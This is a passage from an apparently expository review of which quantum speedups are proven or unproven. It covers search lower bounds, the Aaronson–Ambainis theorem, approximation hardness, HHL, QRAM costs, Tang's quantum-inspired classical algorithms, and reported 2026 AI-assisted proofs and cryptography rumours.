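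Wu and Yang (2026), in *Exponential quantum advantages for decoded quantum interferometry in the streaming setting*, unconditionally prove a quantum advantage in memory for computers that read their input as a stream and cannot store all of it. For a version of polynomial fitting that also puts conditions on derivatives, a quantum computer can reach 93% of the best possible score with exponentially less memory than any classical computer needs to reach 76%. The classical limit holds even with unlimited time and many passes over the data. Wu and Yang also list related quantum algorithms whose apparent speedups in time have disappeared, including one for finding short whole-number solutions to random equations.

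Polynomial fitting modulo a prime has uses in coding theory and cryptography. It is quite different from fitting a curve to measurements or a neural network to text, because in this arithmetic a value close to an allowed one is no better than any other wrong value. Training a neural network depends on reducing errors gradually.

| Problem | Size of speedup | Status of the proof | Structure used |
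|---|---|---|---|
| Factoring and discrete logarithms (Shor) | Superpolynomial; exponential for elliptic curves | Proof of polynomial quantum time; no proof that classical methods must be slower | A repeating sequence of powers |
| Time evolution of quantum systems | Exponential for the hardest systems | Proof of polynomial quantum time; a fast classical method for all systems would remove every exponential quantum speedup in time | Forces that each involve few particles |
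| Ground-state energies | Up to exponential; uncertain for practical cases | Proof only where a good starting state is available | A starting state close to the true one |
| Search among N candidates (Grover) | Quadratic: about 0.79√N queries against N/2 on average | Proof for both quantum and classical queries | Only a fast test for right answers |
| Weak signals in noisy data | About the fourth root of the steps | Comparison with known classical methods | Data that already resemble the signal |
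| Black-box optimization (annealing) | Superpolynomial | Proof for specially designed problems only | An energy gap that stays large enough |
| Random 8-SAT (QAOA with amplitude amplification) | 1.11ⁿ against 1.25ⁿ for a practical solver | Approximate analysis and numerical tests; a theoretical classical algorithm grows more slowly than both | Scores that guide interference |
| Polynomial fitting modulo a prime (DQI) | Superpolynomial over known methods | Proof of DQI's score; proof of classical limits only for queries in a related problem and for memory | Codes with fast decoders |
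| MaxCut (original DQI construction) | None | Proof that the favourable networks are easy classically | Codes with fast decoders |

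## Proofs of what quantum computers cannot speed up

Grover's search works on any list but gives only a quadratic speedup. The larger speedups all depend on some special feature of the problem. Several proven results explain this pattern. Most of them limit only how much a quantum computer can save in queries, meaning reads of its input, and leave open how much it can save in other work.

### Why large speedups need structure

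In most quantum algorithms with a very large speedup, the input is in effect an extremely long sequence of numbers with some regularity, and the task is to find a property of the whole sequence. *The Need for Structure in Quantum Speedups* (Aaronson and Ambainis, 2009) gives period finding, the core of Shor's algorithm, as the standard example. Shor's algorithm works because the sequence is guaranteed to repeat. Theorists call such a guarantee about the input a promise.

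Without a promise, when a question has an answer for every possible string of bits, the possible savings are much smaller. In 1998 Robert Beals and colleagues proved that if a quantum computer can answer such a yes-or-no question with Q queries, a classical computer needs at most about Q⁶. Microsoft (2020) announced that one of its researchers, with Aaronson and two others, had lowered this limit to about Q⁴. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that the limit cannot get much lower, because in October 2026 OpenAI published a question for which the gap is almost that large. Most familiar questions have smaller gaps. The gap is quadratic for finding a marked item, and a quantum computer only halves the number of queries needed to decide whether the number of 1s in a string is odd or even.

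Even a promise about the input may not help much if it doesn't restrict where values appear. In the collision problem, a list of N numbers either has no repeats or contains every number exactly twice, and the task is to find out which. Shuffling the list or renaming the numbers doesn't change the answer, so a Fourier transform has no pattern of positions to detect. A classical computer needs about √N queries and a quantum computer about the cube root of N, or roughly 1,000 and 100 for a million numbers. Aaronson and Ambainis proved that for every yes-or-no problem with this symmetry and enough possible values, a classical computer needs at most about the seventh power of the number of queries a quantum computer needs.

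### Why unstructured search takes about √N queries

Bennett, Bernstein and colleagues (1996), in *Strengths and Weaknesses of Quantum Computing*, proved that no quantum algorithm can search an unstructured list with fundamentally fewer queries than Grover's. They had the result by 1994, before Grover found his algorithm. Their proof shows that after too few queries, a quantum computer's state is nearly the same whether or not the list contains a marked item.

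Suppose an algorithm has to distinguish a list of N positions with one marked from a list of N positions with none marked. When it runs on the unmarked list, each query is a superposition of queries to different positions, and the squared amplitudes for all positions add up to at most 1. Over T queries, they add up to at most T, so at least one of the N positions receives a total of no more than T/N.

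If the algorithm runs again with that position marked, the mark affects only the part of the state that queries that position. If the squared amplitude of that part is q, the query can move the state by at most 2√q. The gates between queries cannot enlarge the difference between the two runs, because quantum gates preserve the distance between two states. The total change is therefore at most the sum of 2√q over all T queries, which is largest when q is 1/N for every query and then equals 2T/√N.

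If T is much smaller than √N, the two final states are almost identical, so any measurement gives almost the same results for both. The number of queries needed to find the mark reliably therefore grows at least as fast as √N.

Bennett and colleagues calculate that after a small number k of queries, a quantum computer's best chance of success is about 4k²/N, compared with k/N for a classical computer. With ten queries and a million positions, the chances are 0.04% and 0.001% respectively. The quantum computer could do much better on the first query only if it already had a large amplitude on the marked position, but nobody knows in advance where that position is.

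### NP-complete problems

Suppose a logic formula has 100 true-or-false variables, and a computer can only test assignments, of which there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Grover's algorithm needs on the order of 2⁵⁰ tests, one after another. At a microsecond per test, that takes about 36 years. Twenty more variables would multiply the time by about a thousand. A microsecond is optimistic, because each test needs many gates and a single round of error checks can take a microsecond by itself.

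A classical computer can do better than this by reading the formula. Schöning's random walk repeatedly picks a condition that the current assignment violates and changes one of the variables in that condition. If each condition involves three variables, the walk needs about three trillion attempts for 100 variables, several hundred times fewer than 2⁵⁰. The search theorem covers only algorithms that treat the formula as a black box, and a quantum algorithm can also read the formula. Amplitude amplification speeds up the random walk, but the running time is still exponential.

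The theorem by Bennett and colleagues rules out an efficient quantum algorithm for NP-complete problems that only tests candidate solutions. They emphasize that it does not rule out every efficient quantum algorithm for these problems. An efficient algorithm would have to exploit some structure in the problems, and decades of research have found nothing in NP-complete problems comparable to the periodic sequence in factoring. This is the main reason experts don't expect such an algorithm.

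Proving that no polynomial-time quantum algorithm exists for NP-complete problems would be at least as hard as proving P ≠ NP. If P equalled NP, a quantum computer could solve these problems in polynomial time by running a classical algorithm. Even if P ≠ NP, quantum computers might still solve them in polynomial time. In the survey *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality*, Aaronson says nobody knows whether a quantum algorithm that did so would imply P = NP or any other unlikely result about classical computers.

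In November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. Aaronson wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that for the first time he felt a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. Even a proof of P ≠ NP would not settle whether quantum computers can solve NP-complete problems efficiently.

### The Aaronson–Ambainis theorem

The fourth-power limit applies to algorithms that give the right answer on every possible input. Shor's algorithm works on a tiny set of very regular inputs. Aaronson and Ambainis considered a third case, algorithms that give the right answer on most inputs, and conjectured that these also cannot reduce the number of queries superpolynomially on yes-or-no questions.

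Proving the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture took 17 years. In *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*, Aaronson (2019) welcomed a proof by Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein that turned out to be wrong. The startup Physical Superintelligence announced Turturean's proof in November 2026. According to *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (Swayne, 2026), the company's research system found the proof on the third day of a run. The proof assistant Lean has checked the main theorem.

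The argument turns a quantum algorithm into a polynomial in the bits of its input. Before the first query, the amplitudes don't depend on the input. Each query can multiply an amplitude by a factor that depends on one input bit, which raises the degree by at most 1. The gates between queries only form weighted sums, which don't raise the degree. After T queries, each amplitude is therefore a polynomial of degree at most T. Probabilities are sums of squared amplitudes, so the probability p of answering yes has degree at most 2T. Beals and colleagues proved this in 1998.

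For example, a quantum computer can find out whether two bits differ with one query. Its probability of answering yes is

p = x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂,

which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they are equal. The degree is 2, as expected for T = 1.

The influence of a bit measures how much p depends on it. It is the squared change in p when that bit alone is flipped, averaged over all inputs. In the example, flipping either bit always changes p from 0 to 1 or back, so both influences are 1. If p is instead the average of N bits, each bit has an influence of only 1/N². But p hardly varies, because the average of many random bits is nearly always close to 1/2.

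Aaronson and Ambainis conjectured that if a polynomial has low degree, its values stay between 0 and 1, and no single bit has much influence on it, then it is nearly constant on random inputs. The low-degree condition excludes a majority vote among N bits, which varies a lot although each bit has little influence. The degree of its polynomial grows with N, so computing it takes many queries. The new proof, described in Aaronson (2026), *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, shows that if such a polynomial has degree d and varies by more than some fixed amount, at least one bit has an influence of about 1/d⁶ or more.

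A classical computer can use these influential bits to estimate p for a given input:

1. It works out how much p still varies over the bits it has not read. If p hardly varies, it outputs the average value of p and stops.
2. Otherwise it reads the bit with the largest influence.
3. It substitutes the value of that bit into p and returns to the first step.

The influences of all the bits add up to at most d, the degree of p. Each reading reduces this total, on average, by the influence of the bit it reads. If the total falls by about 1/d⁶ each time, the computer stops after at most about d⁷ readings, for a fixed level of accuracy. Since d is at most 2T, the number of classical queries is polynomial in T, the number of quantum queries. The estimate may be wrong on a small fraction of inputs.

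This guarantee is weak when the number of queries is small. For ten quantum queries, d can be 20, and 20⁷ is about 1.3 billion. But the best limit Aaronson and Ambainis could prove in 2009 grows exponentially with T.

The simulation may also be slow. The polynomial can have an enormous number of terms, and finding its most influential bit may take exponential time even though reading that bit takes one query. Aaronson and Ambainis obtained a fast simulation only by assuming that classical computers can efficiently count the solutions of NP problems, an assumption few theorists believe.

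The qualification "most inputs" also matters, because an exponential quantum speedup can depend on inputs that almost never occur at random. Aaronson and Ambainis discuss a problem in which the answer is yes if a string contains a certain hidden pattern and no if it differs from every such string in at least a tenth of its positions. A quantum computer needs about log N queries to answer correctly every time, while a classical computer needs nearly √N. But almost all strings belong to the second group, so a classical program that always answers no is right on nearly every input without reading anything.

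### What the theorem leaves untouched

The theorem rules out superpolynomial savings in queries for yes-or-no questions about random data. Soon after the announcement, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos wrote on X that "the dream of quantum supremacy is dead". Quantum supremacy is an older term for a quantum computer doing something that no classical computer can do in practice. Aaronson replied that the theorem excludes only one type, which he and Ambainis had already conjectured didn't exist. The theorem doesn't affect Shor's algorithm, whose input sequence is periodic and therefore far from random, or simulations of physics and chemistry, which generally don't work by querying a black box.

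Takashi Yamakawa and Mark Zhandry proved in 2022 that a quantum computer can have an exponential advantage even on random data if the task is to find something. Their problem uses an error-correcting code, which is a set of allowed sequences of symbols, and a random function that assigns 0 or 1 to each symbol in each position. The task is to find an allowed sequence in which every symbol gets a 1. A proposed solution is quick to check, but a classical computer needs exponentially many queries to the function to find one. A quantum computer can find one efficiently by combining Fourier transforms with a decoder for the code, much as DQI does.

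Yamakawa and Zhandry's result is consistent with the Aaronson–Ambainis theorem. The corresponding yes-or-no question is whether a solution exists, and for a random function the answer is almost always yes, so a classical computer can answer it without any queries. The hard part is finding a solution. Quanta Magazine's *Quantum Algorithms Conquer a New Kind of Problem* (2022) calls this the first fundamentally new kind of problem with an exponential quantum speedup and checkable answers in nearly three decades. It has no known practical use. Although the random function has no structure, Yamakawa and Zhandry chose a highly structured code to make the quantum algorithm work.

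### Unique games and approximate optimization

People who solve optimization problems often accept an answer that is close to the best. Quantum computers can't generally get around NP-completeness this way, because for many problems finding a good enough approximation is NP-hard too. The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002 and OpenAI proved in October 2026, implies that for some problems it is NP-hard to get even slightly closer to the best answer than known efficient algorithms guarantee.

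In a unique game, every variable takes one of k values, and each condition links two variables so that the value of either determines the other, as in x − y = 3 modulo k. If all the conditions can hold at once, a solver can easily find a solution by picking a value for one variable, working out the values that follow, and trying another starting value if there is a contradiction. This method doesn't work when a few conditions have to fail, because the solver doesn't know which ones to ignore. Khot conjectured that, for large enough k, it is NP-hard even to distinguish games where 99% of the conditions can hold together from games where at most 1% can.

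Theorists had already shown that many other optimization problems would share this difficulty. For MaxCut, the best general guarantee is about 88%, from a classical algorithm. It uses semidefinite programming to assign each node an arrow in a high-dimensional space, with the arrows of linked nodes pointing as far apart as possible, and then divides the arrows with a random plane. Earlier proofs of NP-hardness covered only guarantees above 16/17, or about 94%. An efficient quantum algorithm that guaranteed 90% would now imply that quantum computers can solve every NP problem efficiently. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, whom Aaronson quotes, says OpenAI also proved NP-hardness for MaxCut and for constraint satisfaction problems in general without relying on unique games.

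The limit applies to QAOA, quantum annealing and any other quantum method that runs in polynomial time, as long as quantum computers cannot solve NP-hard problems efficiently. But it only limits worst-case guarantees. Networks with a special form may be easier, and classical algorithms already guarantee more than 90% for those in which every node has three links. A quantum computer could also reach the standard guarantee sooner, or find better solutions on customers' actual networks. DQI's apparent advantage on polynomial fitting is similarly limited to a special family of problems. A company that claims such an advantage for routing or scheduling has to demonstrate it against good classical solvers, because no theorem establishes it.

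### Speedups that rest on unproved assumptions

Most claims of a large speedup in time also assume that no comparably fast classical algorithm exists. Shor's algorithm provably factors in polynomial time, but nobody has proved that classical computers need longer. Researchers have often found classical algorithms that match an announced quantum speedup. In Quanta Magazine's *Quantum Speedup Found for Huge Class of Hard Problems* (2025), de Wolf warned that this could still happen to DQI.

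In October 2026, subexponential algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture by Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi that classical algorithms need exponential time to solve 3-SAT in the worst case. Tamindir notes that hundreds of papers had relied on the hypothesis to argue that other problems had no faster algorithms. It also reports that OpenAI checked whether the refutation broke any cryptography and was reasonably confident that it did not. IT-Administrator has since described slightly subexponential classical attacks on structured lattices that build on the refutation. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* points out that the new 3-SAT algorithm still takes more than polynomial time, so P versus NP remains open.

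Confidence in such assumptions came largely from decades of failed attempts to refute them. AI has weakened that kind of evidence. Zvi (2026), who writes a newsletter about AI, reports that OpenAI gave a single model about 4,000 problems for its October release, and that solutions took an average of three hours' worth of computation each. A search on that scale may solve problems that a few dozen specialists could not.

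The assumption that matters most for quantum computing is that classical computers cannot factor quickly, and in late November 2026 a rumour spread that an AI company had found a fast classical method. It began on 24 November, when Aaronson commented on his blog that he had heard many rumours that OpenAI or Anthropic could factor in polynomial time, but did not know how much to believe them. *OpenAI и Anthropic заподозрили во взломе RSA* (2026) reports that he later struck the comment out and asked people not to cite it as confirmation. The next day Aaronson wrote that he was "virtually certain" the companies had important unpublished results in cryptography, but far less sure what they were. According to Freedom Bunker's *After Musk Says He Has “Heard This From A Few People,” Germany* (2026), he added on 27 November that he had specific information about a coming theoretical breakthrough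 that would not immediately endanger current systems. Elon Musk then repeated the rumour about RSA, and Germany's cybersecurity agency said it was examining the matter.

As of early December, a fast classical factoring algorithm was still only a rumour, and no company had announced one. Anthropic published four papers on 30 November, none of them about RSA. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026) traces how the rumour grew.

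The main result in those papers is the quantum algorithm for structured lattices, which extends what quantum computers can do in theory. Cryptographers had chosen these lattice problems on another unproved assumption, that quantum computers could not solve them efficiently. The algorithm is no threat at the key sizes in use, but The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that Anthropic now has less long-term confidence in structured lattices and more in unstructured ones. The cryptographers who reviewed the attack expect improvements soon, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*, but do not know whether any will make it practical.

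If someone found a fast classical method for factoring, quantum computers would lose their speedup on that problem, and we would lose the best evidence that they can solve more problems efficiently than classical computers. The exponential speedup for simulating quantum systems would remain unless classical computers could also simulate the hardest systems efficiently. The proved savings in queries and memory would remain in any case, because their proofs do not assume that any problem takes classical computers a long time.

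## Quantum linear algebra for machine learning, and the classical algorithms that caught up

Many machine learning methods reduce to linear algebra. Fitting a line to data means solving a system of linear equations, and finding the main patterns in a large table means finding the leading eigenvectors of a matrix built from it. In *Quantum algorithm for linear systems of equations* (2008), Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd combined two tools from quantum simulation, time evolution and phase estimation, to solve N equations in a time that grows only with log N. Researchers then used similar ideas to build quantum algorithms for regression, classification, clustering and recommendation. Most of these assume that a quantum computer can read the data in superposition. Classical algorithms with comparable access to the data now do nearly as well as several of the best-known quantum ones.

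### The Harrow–Hassidim–Lloyd algorithm

A system of N linear equations has the form Ax = b, where A is an N-by-N matrix, b is a list of N known numbers and x is the list of unknowns. The Harrow–Hassidim–Lloyd (HHL) algorithm treats A as the Hamiltonian of a physical system. This requires a symmetric matrix, but any matrix can be placed inside a larger symmetric one.

Multiplying an eigenvector of A by A scales it by its eigenvalue. Solving Ax = b therefore only requires writing b as a sum of eigenvectors and dividing each one by its eigenvalue. Suppose A has the rows (3/4, 1/4) and (1/4, 3/4), and b is (1, 0). The eigenvectors are (1, 1), with eigenvalue 1, and (1, −1), with eigenvalue 1/2, and b is half the first plus half the second. Dividing by the eigenvalues leaves the first part unchanged and doubles the second, so x = (1/2, 1/2) + (1, −1) = (3/2, −1/2).

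The quantum computer does this in five steps:

1. It loads b into the amplitudes of a register with about log₂ N qubits.
2. It uses phase estimation to write the eigenvalue λ of each part of b into a second register.
3. It rotates an extra qubit by an angle that depends on λ, so that this qubit's amplitude for 1 is C/λ. The constant C keeps the amplitude from exceeding 1.
4. It runs the phase estimation backwards to erase the eigenvalues, so that the parts can interfere.
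5. It measures the extra qubit. If the result is 1, the amplitudes of the first register are proportional to x. If the result is 0, the attempt has failed.

In the example, C can be 1/2, and measuring the extra qubit gives 1 with probability 5/8. After that result, the first register has amplitudes of about 0.95 and −0.32, which match the solution's ratio of 3 to −1.

HHL's running time is roughly log(N) s²κ²/ε, where s is the largest number of nonzero entries in any row of A, ε is the error in the final state, and κ is the condition number, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest (ignoring signs). One factor of κ appears because small eigenvalues need more precise estimates. The other comes from amplitude amplification, which takes about κ rounds because the success probability can be as low as 1/κ². A standard classical method, conjugate gradients, takes about Ns√κ log(1/ε)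 steps if all the eigenvalues are positive. HHL therefore scales exponentially better in N but worse in s, κ and ε. *Quantum algorithm for systems of linear equations with exponentially improved dependence* (Childs, Kothari and Somma, 2015) reduced the factor of 1/ε to a power of log(1/ε). Researchers have since run tiny versions of HHL on logical qubits.

There is good evidence that the speedup is real for some matrices. Harrow and colleagues showed how to turn any quantum circuit with T gates into a system of equations with a few nonzero entries per row and a condition number of about T. Sampling from the solution gives the circuit's output. As with simulating physics, a classical algorithm that matched HHL on every such system could therefore factor large numbers efficiently.

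### Four conditions for an end-to-end gain

The running-time formula leaves out the time needed to load b, look up entries of A, and read the solution out of the final quantum state as a list of numbers. In practice, HHL gives a large speedup only if b loads quickly, A is sparse or otherwise easy to access, κ is small, and the user needs only a few numbers from the solution.

Loading N arbitrary numbers takes about N gates, as Zhang, Rattew and colleagues explain in *From Bits to Qubits* (2026), a review of data encoding. Extra qubits let many of these gates run at the same time, but classical computers can work in parallel too. Every run must load b again. Loading takes far fewer gates when b has few nonzero entries or follows a formula that a short circuit can compute.

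A sparse matrix is easy to access only if a computer can calculate the positions and values of its nonzero entries from some rule, as when the matrix describes a regular grid. For an arbitrary matrix with s nonzero entries in each of its N rows, a circuit that looks them up needs at least about sN gates.

The exponential gain also requires κ to be no larger than some power of log N. If κ is too large, the user can sometimes reduce it by multiplying A by another matrix, called a preconditioner. Alternatively, HHL can invert only the part of the problem with larger eigenvalues and flag the rest.

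A numerical example illustrates the limit on output. Suppose A has a billion rows with 10 nonzero entries each, κ is 10 and the allowed error is 1%. The solution fits in 30 qubits. Ignoring constants, the formulas give about 30 million steps for one run of HHL and 150 billion for conjugate gradients. Estimating a single average from the solution to within 1% takes about a hundred times as many steps as one run, or 3 billion, which is still a fiftieth of what the classical method needs.

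But reading out all of x takes at least a billion runs, because each measurement returns only one position, and a typical position has a one-in-a-billion chance of coming up. The total is at least 3 × 10¹⁶ steps, about 200,000 times as many as the classical method takes. Even if each run took only 30 steps, a billion runs would take as many steps as three classical passes through the matrix. The measurements would also give only the sizes of the unknowns, not their signs.

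Some questions do have short answers. *New Developments in Quantum Algorithms* (2010) gives the example of a system whose unknowns are all either 1 or −1, where the state can be used to estimate what fraction of them are −1. *Quantum algorithms* (2015) describes another use, checking whether two systems of equations have the same solution. Gundlach and colleagues suggest linear regression with few coefficients, and note that proposals to train neural networks with HHL have to meet the same conditions.

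### QRAM and the hardware to run it

Customer records, images and text can't be generated from a short formula, so quantum algorithms that use them usually assume QRAM. Vittorio Giovannetti, Seth Lloyd and Lorenzo Maccone proposed a design for it in *Quantum random access memory* (2007). An ordinary memory takes an address and returns the item stored there. A QRAM must do this for a superposition of addresses, pairing each address with its own item and leaving the amplitudes unchanged. The stored items can be classical.

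*Architectures for a quantum random access memory* (2008) describes a "bucket-brigade" design, in which the items sit at the ends of a binary tree of switches. The first bit of the address sets the switch at the root to left or right. The second bit passes through that switch and sets the next one, and so on. With 2ⁿ items, a single address sets only n switches, whereas in a conventional layout the address bits control on the order of 2ⁿ, according to the paper.

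A superposition, however, can include every address, and then every switch in the tree matters. The controller cannot save effort by finding out which addresses are in use, because that would be a measurement. Jaques and Rattew (2023) point out in *QRAM* that the gates on an ordinary memory chip are fixed parts that a signal passes through, but in most quantum computers a gate is an action, such as a laser pulse, that a classical controller has to perform each time. They call a QRAM "active" if each lookup among N items takes about N such actions.

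A cleverer circuit can't avoid this overhead in general. N bits of memory can hold 2ᴺ different tables, each of which needs a different circuit, and there aren't enough circuits with far fewer than N gates to cover them all. The proof applies to circuits without intermediate measurements, though Zhang and colleagues expect it to extend to circuits that have them.

Error correction also makes a QRAM active, because classical processors must continually compute corrections for all its qubits. *A distillation-teleportation protocol for fault-tolerant QRAM* (Dalzell, Gilyén and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that an error-corrected QRAM for just 8 gigabytes would need quadrillions of physical qubits.

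Jaques and Rattew argue that anyone who could build such a machine would often have no use for its quantum part. A QRAM that holds a large matrix would come with roughly one classical processor per entry, and those processors could do the linear algebra themselves. Many quantum algorithms, including HHL, in effect apply a polynomial to a matrix. A quantum computer in general needs at least about k lookups to apply a polynomial of degree k. The classical processors can do the same by multiplying the matrix by a vector k times. If they share the work, each multiplication takes about as long as one lookup, so the quantum computer has no advantage.

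The argument has one exception, for sparse matrices on machines large enough that long wires are too expensive but small enough that signals arrive almost instantly. In that case, the quantum computer could be faster by a factor of up to about the square root of the memory size. On still larger machines, the time signals take to cross the QRAM removes this advantage too.

Small QRAMs are useful even when all their gates are counted. Designers of factoring and chemistry algorithms already include lookup tables of roughly 4 kilobytes to 4 megabytes and count about N gates for each lookup. For comparison, the training data for Google's image generator Imagen was about a terabyte.

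The argument about idle processors would not apply to a "passive" QRAM, in which signals pass through the device without outside control. But a passive QRAM would have to work without ordinary error correction, because error correction would make it active. The bucket-brigade design tolerates errors fairly well, because the chance of a failed lookup among N items grows as (log N)² instead of N. With a billion items and an error rate of one in 100,000 for each part, roughly 1% of lookups would fail. Jaques and Rattew think some machine learning tasks could tolerate this, since language models still work reasonably well with their parameters rounded to a few bits. But they found a serious flaw in every passive QRAM proposal they examined.

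A passive device would also act on physical qubits, while a long computation has to keep its data in logical ones. Dalzell and colleagues found a way to connect the two. The QRAM device makes many noisy copies of a state that contains the whole data table. The main processor encodes the copies in logical qubits, combines them into one good copy and uses it to do the lookup by teleportation, which transfers an operation from a prepared state onto the data.

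Teleportation has a random outcome, and most outcomes give each address the item that belongs to a different address. Another lookup corrects this, using a new table that marks where the right and wrong items differ. That lookup usually needs correcting too, but each new table is simpler than the last, and for 2ⁿ items the process finishes within n rounds. The quantum work grows only as a power of n. However, a classical computer has to recalculate the entire table in each round, and for a terabyte of data there can be 43 rounds.

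Zhang and colleagues consider this the most promising way to give an error-corrected computer access to a noisy QRAM. They note that the idle-processor argument applies here too, because classical hardware that could update the tables quickly could also multiply sparse matrices quickly. *Resource-state Quantum RAM for Fast and Error-Correctable Queries* (2025) proposes doing most of the quantum work in a separate "factory" before the data are known. Zhang and colleagues calculate that each lookup would still take about N gates.

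### Tang's classical answer

Even if QRAM added no overhead, some of the best-known speedups would be much smaller than they first appeared. In 2016 Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash published a quantum algorithm for recommending products, which seemed to avoid the usual problems with input and output. Users' preferences can be written as a table with a row for each of m users and a column for each of n products, where each entry shows how much the user likes the product. Kerenidis and Prakash assumed that people's tastes fall into a few types, so that every row is close to a mixture of k patterns and the table is close to a matrix of rank k.

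The quantum algorithm uses phase estimation to find the strongest patterns, keeps only the part of a user's row that fits them, and measures the resulting state. The measurement returns one product, with a probability proportional to the square of its estimated rating. The user needs only one product, so there is no readout problem. The running time grows with the logarithm of the table's size, while the classical methods known at the time took time proportional to m and n.

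Tang tried to prove that no classical algorithm could match the quantum algorithm for recommendations, but found one that came close and described it in *A quantum-inspired classical algorithm for recommendation systems* (2018). The quantum algorithm needs its data in a particular structure so that it can load rows quickly, and Tang realized that a classical computer could use the same structure.

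The structure is a binary tree for each row. The lowest level holds the squares of the entries, and every node above holds the sum of the two below it. For the row (3, 1, 1, 5), the lowest level is 9, 1, 1 and 25, the next is 10 and 26, and the top is 36. A quantum computer uses these sums to prepare a state with amplitudes of 3/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 5/6. A classical computer can use them to pick an entry at random. From the top, it goes right with probability 26/36 and then right again with probability 25/26, so it picks the last entry with probability 25/36. Measuring the quantum state would give the last entry with the same probability. Picking entries this way on a classical computer is called length-squared sampling, and it takes about 30 steps for a row with a billion entries.

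Tang's algorithm uses such samples in three steps:

1. It picks a small number of rows, favouring long ones, and then a small number of columns. The strongest patterns in this small matrix are enough to describe those in the full table, as Alan Frieze, Ravi Kannan and Santosh Vempala had shown in 1998. Each pattern is a weighted sum of the sampled rows.
2. It estimates how much of each pattern the user's row contains. To estimate the overlap of two vectors u and v, it picks positions i with probability uᵢ²/|u|² and averages the values of |u|²vᵢ/uᵢ. On average, this gives the sum of all the products uᵢvᵢ.
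3. It now has the user's estimated ratings as a weighted sum of the sampled rows, but writing out that sum would take too long. Instead, it samples an entry from one of the rows, calculates the same entry of the sum, and accepts or rejects it with a probability that makes the final choice follow the right distribution.

The first step works only if the matrix has low rank. When every row is a mixture of ten patterns, a modest sample of rows will contain all ten. But if a matrix has a billion unrelated rows of equal length, a sample of a thousand gives no information about the rest. The number of samples Tang's algorithm needs depends on the sum of the matrix's squared entries, divided by the square of the weakest pattern's strength. This ratio is about k for a matrix with k equally strong patterns, and at least N for an N × N matrix whose N patterns all matter.

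Tang's running time includes a factor of about k¹², which is a trillion for ten patterns. Tang described the algorithm as impractical in this form but expected others to reduce the exponents. *Quantum-inspired algorithms in practice* (2019) reports that calculating directly with the full vectors is so fast that sampling is faster only for extremely large matrices. Tang's result matters mainly as a standard of comparison. Tang argues that when researchers assume a quantum algorithm can load data quickly, they should compare it with classical algorithms that can use length-squared sampling.

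The same approach soon worked for other problems. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which a dataset varies most. For an m × n table and an error of ε, Nghiem (2026), in *Toward speedup without quantum coherent access*, gives the running time of a 2014 quantum algorithm for this as log(mn)/ε³ and that of Tang's classical version as 1/ε⁶ + log(mn)/ε⁴. Both grow at most logarithmically with the size of the table, but the classical algorithm slows down more as the error shrinks. For a table with 10¹² entries, it takes about 35 times as many steps as the quantum one at an error of 10%, and about 25,000 times as many at 1%. Lloyd, who co-developed both HHL and the 2014 algorithm, worked with Tang and András Gilyén on a classical algorithm for low-rank regression, which includes solving low-rank systems of equations.

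### Which speedups survive

For low-rank data, the quantum algorithms can still be faster by a polynomial factor, which is sometimes large. According to Jaques and Rattew, applying a polynomial of degree k takes about k lookups on a quantum computer and k⁹ steps with the leading classical sampling method. For degree 10, that is about 10 lookups against a billion steps. But the comparison assumes that QRAM needs few resources to run. With an active QRAM, the classical processors that control it could do the work just as quickly.

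Classical algorithms can also handle some sparse matrices of high rank. If each row has s nonzero entries, then after multiplying a vector by the matrix k times, each entry of the result depends on at most sᵏ entries of the original vector. With s = 10, that limit is 100,000 entries for k = 5, however large the matrix is, but 10⁵⁰ for k = 50. Solving linear equations this way requires a polynomial in the matrix whose degree grows roughly in proportion to κ, so the classical method works only if κ is very small.

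The exponential speedup therefore survives for sparse, high-rank systems whose condition number is too large for this classical method but no more than a power of log N. The matrices that Harrow and colleagues built from quantum circuits are of this kind. The circuits that look up the entries of A and prepare b must also be short. Zhang and colleagues call finding such data an open challenge and say that examples with practical value are still scarce. The Hamiltonians of molecules and materials are a natural candidate because each comes from a short list of interactions, whereas a table of customer ratings has no such short description.

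Nghiem's recent method tries to do without QRAM. A classical computer processes the matrix entries once and produces an explicit quantum circuit that represents the matrix. The circuit can be short, but in general it needs about one extra qubit per nonzero entry. The earlier example with a billion unknowns has 10 billion nonzero entries, so it would need about 10 billion extra logical qubits, along with the classical processors to control them. The running time also grows with the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The exponential speedup had survived for sparse, high-rank and well-conditioned matrices, but for these the square root is at least √N/κ (after scaling the largest eigenvalue to 1), so the speedup disappears.

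Nghiem's method does better when the matrix is a sum of a few products of small, simple pieces, because it then needs far fewer extra qubits. It is also faster at finding principal components to high precision if the leading eigenvalues are well separated, because its running time grows with powers of log(1/ε) instead of 1/ε. The memory saving proved in *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* comes from using each sample as it arrives and then discarding it. For a system of N equations, this takes about N samples, so there is no comparable saving in time.

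## Learning tasks where a quantum advantage has been proved

Tang's result showed that comparing a quantum algorithm only with known classical ones is risky. For a few learning tasks, there are proofs of a quantum advantage over every possible classical learner. Some show that the quantum learner is faster, assuming that a cryptographic problem is hard. Others show that it needs less memory or data, and these require no such assumption.

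### Labels defined by discrete logarithms

In 2021 Yunchao Liu, Srinivasan Arunachalam and Kristan Temme described a learning task that a quantum computer can do efficiently and a classical computer cannot, provided that discrete logarithms are hard to compute classically. The learner sees some labelled numbers from 1 to p − 1, where p is a large prime, and has to label new ones. Each number is a power of a fixed number g, modulo p, and the exponent is its discrete logarithm. The label is + if the logarithm lies in a secret half of the range, and − otherwise.

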